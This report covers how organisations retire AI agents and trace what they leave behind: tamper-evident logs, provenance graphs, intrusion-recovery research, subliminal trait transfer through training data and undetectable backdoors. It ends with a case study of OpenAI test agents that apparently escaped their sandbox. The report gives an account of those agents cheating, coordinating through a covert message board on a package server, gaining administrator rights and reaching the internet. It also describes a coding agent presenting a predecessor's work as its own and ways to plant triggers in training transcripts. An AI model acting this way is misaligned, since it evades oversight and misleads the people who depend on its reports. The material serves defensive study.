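Agents that employees build for themselves are the hardest to distinguish from people in activity logs. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes data that the security company Nudge Security collected from its customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven. Agents often used the key or OAuth permission of the employee who created them, so logs recorded their actions under the employee's name. An agent could also keep the same access after that employee changed jobs.

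A borrowed account also means more systems to check when the agent is retired. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that an agent launched from an employee's account can inherit all the employee's permissions, which may have accumulated over many years. The organisation then has to check every system the employee could use, including those unrelated to the agent's task.

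If an agent acts through an employee's account, it may be possible to separate its actions from the employee's by comparing the account's log with the agent platform's record of when the agent ran. This works poorly if the employee was working at the same time. Recording both identities from the start is better, so that each log entry names the agent that acted and the person who authorised it.

### What the record has to contain

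| Content | Use at retirement |
|---|---|
| Prompts and model version | Explains why the agent acted, and which instructions a replacement might inherit |
| Tool calls, with their inputs | Lists the files, jobs, orders and messages to check |
| Credentials used or created | Identifies the keys to revoke |
| Delegations | Identifies the helpers to stop or transfer |
| Memory writes | Locates notes that other agents may still follow |
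| Outcomes | Separates actions that succeeded, failed or have an unknown result |

The record should identify a credential without containing it, for example by storing a short hash of the key, called a fingerprint. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agents, used to log the first eight characters of its server's access token. It now logs a fingerprint, but the old entries still contain those characters because its audit log is designed never to change.

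The record of each outcome should include the other party's reference number, such as the bank's number for a payment. If an entry reads only "payment sent", an employee has no number to look up.

The record also has to be kept after the agent is decommissioned, because the agent's effects can continue. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that a new agent may also take over the old one's inputs and memory, and suggests combining their logs when this happens. Few organisations could do this now. Gravitee found that one in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier.

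### Detecting an altered entry

Someone with access to an ordinary log can change an entry without leaving a trace. A hash chain prevents this by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

Suppose a log contains three payments of €120, €450 and €80. A toy hash function can show how the chain works:

new hash = last three digits of (7 × previous hash + amount),

starting from zero. Someone later changes the second payment to €950.

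| Entry | Original amount | Recorded hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | €450 | 290 | 790 |
| 3 | €80 | 110 | 610 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 790, which does not match the recorded 290. If the forger also replaces 290 with 790, the third entry fails the check, because its hash should now be 610 and the log still has 110. If the forger then changes 110 to 610, the log is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original final hash, 110, where the forger could not alter it can detect the change.

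The organisation therefore has to send the latest hash at regular intervals to a place the agent can't control. The organisation can also use that copy to detect whether someone has deleted the last few entries, which would leave the rest of the chain intact.

The toy function is far too weak for real use, because changing the second payment to €1,450 would produce the same hash, 290. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody is known to have found two inputs with the same hash.

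### Proving that a log has only grown

Checking an early entry against the final hash of a chain means recalculating every hash in between. A Merkle tree, the structure used earlier to compare folders, makes the check much shorter. It hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash covers the whole log.

Let A, B and C be the hashes of three entries, and let H be the hash function. The root is

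*R*₃ = H(H(A, B), C).

When a fourth entry with hash D arrives, the root becomes

*R*₄ = H(H(A, B), H(C, D)).

To prove that it has only added entries to the log, the operator gives the auditor three values: H(A, B), C and D. The auditor combines the first two and checks the result against the *R*₃ saved earlier, then combines all three and checks the result against *R*₄. If both match, the auditor knows, without reading any entries, that the first three are the same in both versions of the log.

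The proof that an entry belongs to the log stays short as the log grows. For a log of a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

Small design errors can weaken the proof. When a level of the tree had an odd number of hashes, older NovaFabric logs repeated the last one, so a log of A, B, C had the same root as a log of A, B, C, C. Newer logs avoid this by making the root depend on the log's size. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of a log and show each to a different auditor. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each root, which lets auditors check that they all have the same one.

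### How NovaFabric records an agent

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, combines these techniques. The recorder works without changes to the agent's own logic:

1. It intercepts model calls, tool calls and network requests as they leave the agent's process.
2. It searches the record for secrets, removes those it recognises and notes where they were.
3. It calculates a hash for each file in the record.
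4. If the organisation chooses to seal the record, the software signs the hashes, can obtain a timestamp from an outside authority, and adds the seal to a Merkle log.

Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric's recorder captured every expected model call and every expected Model Context Protocol tool call. But the records covered on average only 65% of the types of evidence each scenario required, because NovaFabric does not yet capture some kinds of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili evaluated his own software, and no independent verifier had yet used its exported evidence.

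A second report, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), covers a newer version from October and lists several limits that matter when retiring an agent. If the recorder fails or falls behind, the agent keeps running and some events are lost. A separate file lists known losses, so anyone relying on the record should read that file first.

The recorder also stores full prompts and model responses, even at its lowest setting. It searches for secrets by matching known patterns, and it misses passwords, bearer tokens and some cloud keys. The archive can therefore become another place that holds a retired agent's credentials.

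The format has links for delegations and for memory reads and writes. The memory links show which agent wrote a bad note and which agents read it. But the report lists only three types of link that capture itself writes: what a run consumed, what produced an item, and which earlier run a replay repeated. An organisation should check that its setup records delegations and memory writes before relying on the record to find them.

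### Unaltered, complete and true

A record can be unaltered since someone wrote it and still be incomplete or false. Hashing protects only against later changes.

If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the recorder, the tool's actions produce no entries, and the hashes of the remaining entries still match. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise notes that the Merkle log cannot reveal an entire run that was never entered in it. Numbering the entries helps reveal a missing action only if that action received a number.

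The best way to check that an activity record is complete is to compare it with a list that someone else keeps. If the bank has 412 payment orders from the agent and the activity record has 411, the record is missing one. The accounting system's list of keys and the mail server's log can be used in the same way.

A false entry can have a valid hash and signature. Whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record, and no later check would detect it. An agent that writes its own transcript could falsify an entry before the recorder hashes it. An agent may also accurately record a tool's mistaken report that a payment succeeded.

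Organisations can reduce this risk by collecting evidence from the services an agent calls. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a design called Notarized Agents, in which outside services sign receipts for the calls they receive and publish them in an encrypted log. The agent's owner can then reconstruct its actions without trusting the agent or its operator. The design requires each service to cooperate, and many services that a retired agent has used will not.

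### Keeping evidence and erasing personal data

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

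An agent that matches invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the manufacturer could choose its own retention period under the Act. Six months would be too short in any case, because the records of the agent's first six months would be gone by the time it retired after a year of work.

Keeping logs for longer conflicts with data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in some circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data. Deleting their details from a hash-chained log would break the chain, which would look like tampering.

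The organisation can resolve this by encrypting each person's data with a separate key before hashing it. To erase the data, it destroys that person's key. The encrypted text stays in the log and its hash still matches, but nobody can read it.

NovaFabric offers this as an experimental feature, but only for records made with the option switched on. It does not cover images or other binary files. The organisation also has to make sure that no backup contains a copy of the key.

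Sometimes the organisation must keep the data despite an erasure request. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, and NovaFabric blocks the destruction of a key while a legal hold is active. Its holds apply to a whole registry of records, so a dispute with one supplier would delay every erasure request. Seyedkazemi Ardebili plans to make holds more specific.

### The privacy objection

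Detailed records of an agent's activity often reveal a lot about the person it works for. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to monitor than people because their activity passes through a few providers. Outsiders could also use an agent's identifier to track it across services, much as advertisers use cookies, and infer its user's preferences.

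The paper's main response is to match the amount of data recorded to the risk. An agent that trades shares would need a fuller record than one that suggests films. Access can also vary. Researchers might receive only totals, while an investigator who needs names would have to show a compelling reason or get independent approval. The paper also suggests a data trust, whose representatives would decide on users' behalf who may use the records.

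These measures limit who reads the data but do not remove the risk of theft or a later change of policy. Collecting less data is safer, and retiring an agent does not require a complete record of its activity. To find an agent's keys, payments and helpers, an administrator mostly needs to know which tool the agent called, when, on what target and with what result. An organisation could keep those details for the agent's whole life and delete most prompts much sooner. It would also need to keep the text of memory writes, because someone has to read a note to judge whether it is harmful.

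Deleting prompts may leave investigators unable to learn why the agent acted. That risk seems acceptable for an agent that handles routine invoices, but less so for one with administrator rights.

### The example agent's six traces

A good activity record would list five of the invoicing agent's six traces:

| Trace | What the record would list | What it would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Script and month-end job | The edit and the command that created the job | Later runs of the job, which the company's scheduler starts |
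| Helper's API key | The key's identifier and the delegation to the helper | Keys that the helper created, unless it has a linked record |
| Queued payment | The order and the bank's reference number | Whether the money leaves on Wednesday |
| Note in shared memory | The text and the time of writing | Which other agents read it, unless they keep records too |
| Email to the supplier | The recipient and the text | What the supplier did with it |
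| Transcripts in a training set | Nothing about the training set | The copying, which the company did itself |

The transcripts may come from the activity record, but the agent did not add them to the training set, so the company has to find that copy through the records of whoever prepared the training data.

On the day the company retires the agent, an employee searches the record for every action under the agent's identifier and those of its helpers. The search finds 412 payment orders, with the same reference numbers as the 412 on the bank's list. If the bank's list is complete, the company can certify that the agent placed no other orders at that bank under its own identity. The certificate would not cover an order the agent placed while logged in as a clerk, because both lists would show it as the clerk's.

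## Tracing what was derived from the agent's output

An activity record lists what a retired agent did, but not what others later did with the results. If another agent read the invoicing agent's note and then paid a supplier without a second check, the payment appears under the other agent's identifier. To find such effects, an organisation needs a provenance record, which shows what each file, decision or piece of data came from and who was responsible for it.

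### Provenance as a graph

W3C's *PROV-DM*, a standard from the consortium that sets many of the web's formats, describes provenance with three kinds of node:

- An entity is a piece of data or another thing, such as a file.
- An activity uses or produces entities, as one run of a program does.
- An agent is whoever bears responsibility, which in this standard can be a person as well as a program.

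Arrows connect the nodes. If a program reads a price list and writes a quotation, one arrow records that the program's run used the price list, and another records that the run generated the quotation. An investigator who follows both arrows learns that the quotation may depend on the price list.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding nodes for prompts, model calls, responses and tool runs. A developer adds a short label to each tool, and the software automatically records the tool's inputs and outputs. An investigator can query these records to find which later outputs a particular agent interaction affected, or where an error entered the workflow.

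Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent chooses the settings for each layer and takes its earlier choices into account, so one bad choice can affect every layer above it. They call their evaluation preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

### Following the effects forward

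An investigator who has such a graph can find everything that may depend on a retired agent's output:

1. Mark every item the agent wrote.
2. Mark every process that later read a marked item.
3. Mark every item that process wrote after the reading.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they mark nothing new.

Let *T*₀ be the set of items the agent wrote. Each round produces

*T*ₖ₊₁ = *T*ₖ ∪ { items that some process wrote after reading an item in *T*ₖ },

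and the search ends when *T*ₖ₊₁ = *T*ₖ.

Suppose an agent writes a table of exchange rates, and the log for that day contains these entries:

| Time | Process | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Retired agent | Nothing | Rate table |
| 10:00 | Pricing program | Rate table | Price list |
| 11:00 | Payroll program | Staff list | Payslips |
| 12:00 | Website program | Price list | Product page |

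The first round marks the pricing program and the price list, and the second marks the website program and the product page. A third round marks nothing new, so the payslips stay unmarked.

Now suppose a search program reads every file at 13:00 and writes an index. At 14:00 the payroll program uses the index to look up an employee's address, then writes a corrected payslip. The trace marks the index, the payroll program and the payslip, although the address does not depend on exchange rates. Within a few days, it would mark the work of nearly everyone who uses the search program.

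The trace can also miss a real dependence. If a salesperson reads a price on the product page and types it into a quotation, the log shows only that the salesperson wrote the quotation. The quotation stays unmarked even if the price is wrong.

A mark means that an item may depend on the agent's output. An unmarked item may still depend on it, because the trace follows only paths in the log and misses any dependency the log doesn't record.

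### What intrusion recovery research found

Operating-system researchers developed these methods to repair computers after break-ins. King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* describes a program, BackTracker, that instead traces backward from something suspicious, such as an unfamiliar file, and displays the earlier files and processes that could have affected it. In several real attacks on computers King and Chen had set up as bait, BackTracker highlighted how the intruder got in.

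Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) combined backward tracing with forward tracing and repair in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*. Taser logs operations on files, processes and network connections. After an intrusion, it traces the attack back to its source, marks everything that depends on that source, and restores the marked files from an earlier snapshot. It then replays the legitimate changes to those files.

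The researchers tested six incidents and varied how many kinds of dependence Taser followed. A cautious policy followed almost all of them, including every file a process read. A minimal policy ignored ordinary file reading and followed only stronger links, such as one process starting another. They compared both with simply undoing everything since the attack. These are the results when recovery began a week later:

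| Incident | Repairs needed | Undo everything: wrongly undone | Cautious: wrongly undone / missed | Minimal: wrongly undone / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal file storage | 507 | 4,154 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Deleted source code | 739 | 5,338 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered student grades | 167 | 4,617 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered database | 3 | 2,557 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Misplaced software | 350 | 5,006 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
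| Weak guest password | 39 | 4,982 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The cautious policy missed nothing but undid some legitimate work, while the minimal policy missed some things but undid no legitimate work. Goel and colleagues recommend running several policies and having a person examine only the items where the results differ. Tracing a week of activity took about an hour.

Manual tuning made the cautious results look better. In the file storage incident, the attacker had added an account to the password file, which every later login reads, so Taser at first marked every later login. The researchers configured it to ignore reads of that file. This fixed the problem, but two of the policies then missed the attacker's second login.

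In the guest password incident, one web server process handled requests from many people. Taser's cautious policy wrongly undid 11 changes when Taser treated each connection separately, and 701 when it treated the whole process as one unit. AI agents that handle many tasks pose the same problem. If an agent starts each task with an empty context and shares no memory between tasks, an investigator can treat each task as a separate process. If the agent keeps a memory, a single marked note can cause everything it writes afterwards to be marked.

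In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, Kim, Wang and colleagues reduced both errors by rerunning affected work. Their system, Retro, first restores whatever the unwanted action changed. It then reruns later actions whose inputs have changed, using the corrected inputs. If an action's inputs are equivalent to the originals, Retro does not rerun it or follow its effects.

This last test can save a great deal of work. In one real attack, the intruder changed the administrator's password. With the test, Retro repaired one process, two function calls and four files. Without it, Retro repaired 430 processes, 20 function calls and 274 files. The test didn't help when an attacker replaced the program that handles logins, because every later session depended on that program. Retro had to repair 530 processes and 303 files with or without the test.

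Retro fully repaired all ten attacks the researchers tried, including the six from Taser. Six of the ten repairs needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. With Retro running, a conference website ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day, and the heaviest workloads ran 89–127% slower and produced 100–150 GB a day.

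Retro assumes that the attacker has not altered the operating system's kernel and that the relevant logs still exist. When a repair would change something that an outsider has already received, Retro prompts a person to decide what to do. It works on only one machine. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich extended it to several machines in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, but only as an early prototype.

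Rerunning an AI agent's work is harder, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An organisation can still rerun selectively, as Retro does, by repeating only the calls whose prompts contained marked text. It should then compare the new decisions with the original ones, such as whether to approve an invoice, and ignore differences in wording.

### Memories, summaries and skills

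Agents that learn from experience turn old output into new forms. An agent may condense 30 memory entries into a summary, add the summary to a search index, and save a successful series of steps as a skill or a cached plan. If one of the 30 entries came from a retired agent, deleting that entry leaves the summary, the index record and the skill or plan in place. These may not contain the original words, so searching for the text may not find them.

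Forward tracing can find them if each stored item lists the items it came from. The repair then follows Retro's pattern. The organisation rewrites the summary from the other 29 entries, rebuilds the index record, and discards the plan so the agent has to make a new one. If no list exists, the safest option is to delete every summary and plan made after the entry appeared, which also discards useful ones.

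Showing that such a repair worked means checking every relevant place where the stored content could become active again. Among 683 papers, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* found a lot of work on admitting and retrieving stored content, but little on repairing what was derived from it or on testing agents after they resume learning. An organisation that relies on such a repair therefore has little published evidence of how often it succeeds.

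The survey also separates permission to store an item from permission to let it influence a decision. Under this distinction, an organisation can keep a suspect note as evidence while blocking agents from retrieving it.

Content can become unsafe even if nobody wrote anything harmful. For example, a note that one supplier's invoices need no second check may have been reasonable for small orders, but an agent could generalise it into a rule for all trusted suppliers. A reviewer who reads only the original note would find nothing wrong.

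### How leftover work affects the next agent

A replacement agent often starts from the files its predecessor left. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects coding agents. They had agents built on three open-weight models attempt tasks from the existing benchmarks DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. They kept 198 cases in which the agent had submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed.

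Five other agents then attempted the same tasks, once from a clean start and once from the leftover state. Both times they received the original request, with no mention of the earlier failed attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, leftover | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
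| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 38.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 71.4 | 36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 42.9 | 20.6 |

Every agent did much worse with the leftover work than from a clean start, even though the typical DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to acceptance bias, a tendency to treat inherited work as defining what remains to be done. In 59–88% of failed DeepSWE runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents could have fixed most of these faults, since they passed 73–88% of those tests from a clean start.

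All of the agents looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them and started over. In one run, Gemini inspected the changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted without editing a file. Its final message described the earlier agent's work as its own. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, however, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it.

The study selected leftover work that was wrong but looked finished, so it does not show how correct work affects a successor. It also did not test whether a warning would help. Still, it is good evidence that a retired agent's mistakes can persist in its successor's work without any key, job or hidden instruction. An organisation can avoid this by starting the replacement from a version that predates the leftover work, if provenance records identify one.

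### Traits that pass through training data

Training makes tracing harder because a model's weights do not list which examples shaped them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

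1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains something other than numbers.
4. Train a "student" model on the rest.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation for teachers and students that start from the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait moves its weights in some direction. Under suitable conditions, training a student to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a similar direction, even if the output is unrelated to the trait.

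Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can occur between models that are not closely related, contrary to what this explanation suggested, but that it is much weaker. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students named the teacher's favoured animal more often than every control did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

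*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen. This conflicts less with Tang and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the largest rise in that test, from 11.9% to 13.2%, was about the size of the weak effects they could detect only by comparing thousands of runs. For a company, the main risk is training a new model from the same base model as the retired agent.

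Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it when they trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, 50.4% of a student model's answers named wolves under the prompt it had trained with, compared with 12.9% with no prompt and 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so the effect is not purely a product of LoRA.

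It is hard to certify that a model lacks a fragile trait, because a test under the wrong prompt can miss it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers that the previous one produced. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten.

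When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity had still shifted toward the teachers' preference on every question. A model can therefore pass a behavioural test and still have the trait. The researchers chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the rates may not be typical.

Filtering the training data is also unreliable. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that faithful paraphrases transmitted a preference for dolphins, which rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait may miss the change.

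STIFLE, a newer method described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), looks more promising. It identified and prevented the transfer of traits without harming performance on the task, and an organisation could use such a method in its next training run. The tests mostly concern harmless preferences, however. A retired agent with no unwanted trait has none to pass on, so it is also useful to test the agent while it can still run, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests.

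### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Some changes to a model's weights may be impossible to detect in practice. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about models built by a malicious trainer.

The first applies to any model, provided the inspector can only send it inputs. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. An inspector without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which cryptographers believe no practical computer can do.

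The second result holds even if the inspector has the weights and training data, but it covers only certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and apply to an inspector with limited computing time. They show that such backdoors can exist, but not that they are common. The stronger proof does not cover today's large language models.

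*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can do through training data alone. If the attacker can influence training only by labelling examples as triggers or ordinary inputs, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a model that also recognises the triggers.

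If the installed backdoor errs on at most a fraction *ε* of triggers and at most a fraction *ε* of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy errs on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found that the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together for a learnable rule and both stayed at chance for a cryptographic one.

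Neither result fully covers a company that trained a model on a retired agent's transcripts. The agent did not control the random numbers used in training, so it could not have used the second construction. But it wrote the transcripts and could have tailored the text to a trigger, a case that Kaneko's proof excludes. The company may also have no examples of the trigger to learn from. Inspecting the model could reveal a backdoor, but it cannot show that none exists.

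### Inspecting, unlearning, restoring or retraining

An organisation that has trained a model on suspect data has four main options.

| Remedy | What it can show | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the model | The behaviours tested are absent or rare | Knowing what to test for | Misses hidden traits and triggers |
| Unlearn the data | The measured influence is within a tolerance | The data and a valid way to measure its effect | Influence may remain outside the test |
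| Restore an earlier checkpoint | The model never trained on the data | A saved copy from before first exposure | Loses all later training |
| Retrain without the data | The new model never trained on the data | A complete list of the training data | Cost |

Inspection and unlearning leave the exposed weights in use, so the organisation has to argue from tests that little influence remains. Restoring and retraining replace those weights, so the organisation relies instead on provenance records, much as someone rebuilding a server relies on knowing what went into it. Provenance records are the stronger basis for a certificate because the organisation does not need to know which trait or trigger to look for.

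The computing time needed to remove the transcripts' influence from a model depends on when they entered training. Suppose a run lasts 30 days and first uses the transcripts on day 24. The organisation can restore the checkpoint from the end of day 23 and repeat the last seven days without them, which takes about 23% of the original computing time. If it had shuffled the transcripts into the whole dataset, the model could have first trained on them on day 1, and every later checkpoint would be affected.

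LoRA can make the repair almost free. It calculates each working weight matrix as

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *W*₀ is the original matrix, *B* and *A* are the trained add-on, *r* is the add-on's size and *α* controls its strength. If the company kept the add-on in a separate file, it can delete the file and return to *W*₀ exactly. This removes the transcripts' influence only if *W*₀ was never trained on them or on anything derived from them.

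Derived data is easy to overlook. If a model trained on the transcripts has generated examples for another training set, forward tracing should mark the first model, the examples and any model trained on them. Vo and colleagues showed over ten generations that a trait can survive several such steps. An organisation that retrains the first model but keeps its synthetic examples could bring the trait back.

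Retraining is hard to justify for a routine invoicing agent whose transcripts look ordinary and whose model passed its tests. It makes more sense if someone may have hijacked the agent, or if the new model will control payments. In less serious cases, the organisation can keep the model and state that it has tested for known problems but cannot rule out other problems.

### The example agent's memory note and transcripts

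The invoicing agent wrote in its note that one supplier's invoices need no second check. Suppose the shared memory logs every read. An employee finds in the log that only the company's payment agent has read the note, and that it first did so in March. After that first read, the payment agent wrote a summary of trusted suppliers, saved a plan that skips the second check, and approved 30 invoices from this supplier.

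The employee blocks retrieval of the note and keeps a copy. The company has the summary rewritten without the note, rebuilds the search index and deletes the plan. A clerk then runs the missing check on all 30 invoices. If 29 pass and one is a duplicate, the trace has led the company to one payment it needs to recover.

Finally, the employee submits a test invoice from the supplier and confirms that the payment agent requests a second check. The employee repeats the test a month later, in case the agent has rebuilt the rule from its own past decisions. If the read log is complete, the company can certify that nothing recorded as derived from the note remains active in its memory stores. The certificate does not cover the note's effects on people, such as a clerk who read it on a screen and stopped checking that supplier's invoices.

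What the company does with the transcripts depends on whether anyone has trained on them. If the records of every training run show that none has used the dataset, the company removes the transcripts from the dataset and all its copies. It can then certify that none of its own models was trained on them.

Suppose instead that the company has already trained a LoRA add-on and used the resulting model to generate 5,000 practice invoices for a second dataset. An employee deletes the add-on, removes the transcripts and the practice invoices, and checks whether any other model was trained on either. The company then trains a new add-on from the original weights. If the data records are complete, the company can certify that the new add-on did not learn from the agent's transcripts or the practice invoices.

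The company that provides the agent's underlying model may hold its own copies of the conversations. If it will not disclose whether it trained on them, the verdict for its models is undetermined. The verdict would also be undetermined for the original weights under the manufacturer's new add-on, if the provider released those weights after the agent began work.

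## A test in practice: the clean-up after the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies then had to remove what the agents had left behind, and OpenAI had to do it twice. Their reports show how several of the practices described so far worked on real systems.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let them all download software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report, many agents tried to cheat. They used the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass.

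Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour.

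OpenAI was responding to an incident, not carrying out a planned retirement. It kept launching agents with the research model after the first clean-up and did not withdraw the model until late July. It had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, its standard product settings reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent leaves something harmful behind, but better evidence of what a clean-up can miss even when a company controls the servers, the model and the transcripts.

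### The first clean-up

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server to ask whether other agents had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. By 4 July, they had overloaded it and caused an outage.

OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account, software that had been added and settings that had been changed. On 5 July, they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the requests that agents could make. It had a rebuilt server online early on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

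The rebuilt server blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after it came online, agents reached the internet through it. They set up a new message board on the server that afternoon.

Each measure had worked within a narrow scope:

- Revocation withdrew the credentials that OpenAI knew about. It could not prevent the new message board, which needed no login, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
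- Rebuilding the server removed the old messages and the agents' changes. The new server still had features that agents could misuse and flaws that nobody had found.
- Blocking the known flaw closed one route to administrator rights, but agents later found others.
- Preserving the storage kept evidence that a wipe would have destroyed. OpenAI's list of events goes back to 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the old server, and the preserved copy probably helped to establish that date.

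OpenAI could have certified on 7 July that the old messages were no longer on the live server, but not that agents had no way to leave new ones.

OpenAI explains that the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

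Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), published before the full report, instead describes OpenAI discovering the messages and trying to shut the operation down in early July, with only partial success. OpenAI's later account is more credible on this point because it is more detailed and less flattering to the company. It also explains why the new board went unnoticed, since responders who do not know about a channel have no reason to check that it stays closed.

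### Influence that may have survived in the weights

OpenAI reports that it trained the research model while the first message board existed. Training began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. During training, the model's agents could read messages that earlier agents had left.

Wiping the server removed those messages but not anything the model had learned from using them. The manufacturer would face the same problem if it deleted the invoicing agent's note from shared memory but kept a model trained on the agent's transcripts.

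OpenAI's review of its training records supports this explanation. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and were sometimes rewarded for work they completed that way. OpenAI concludes that training probably made it easier for the model to think of using the server as a message board.

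The timing alone does not prove that the first board caused the second. The agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board on that server to copy, so the July agents might also have come up with the idea themselves. Both groups faced similar pressures. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the July board were among those 198. An agent that can't solve its task and shares a server with other agents has a reason to look for help there, whatever its training.

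OpenAI also believes the habit of improvising channels began with approved training, in which agents cooperate through an official tool. If so, the model might have acquired the habit even without the first board.

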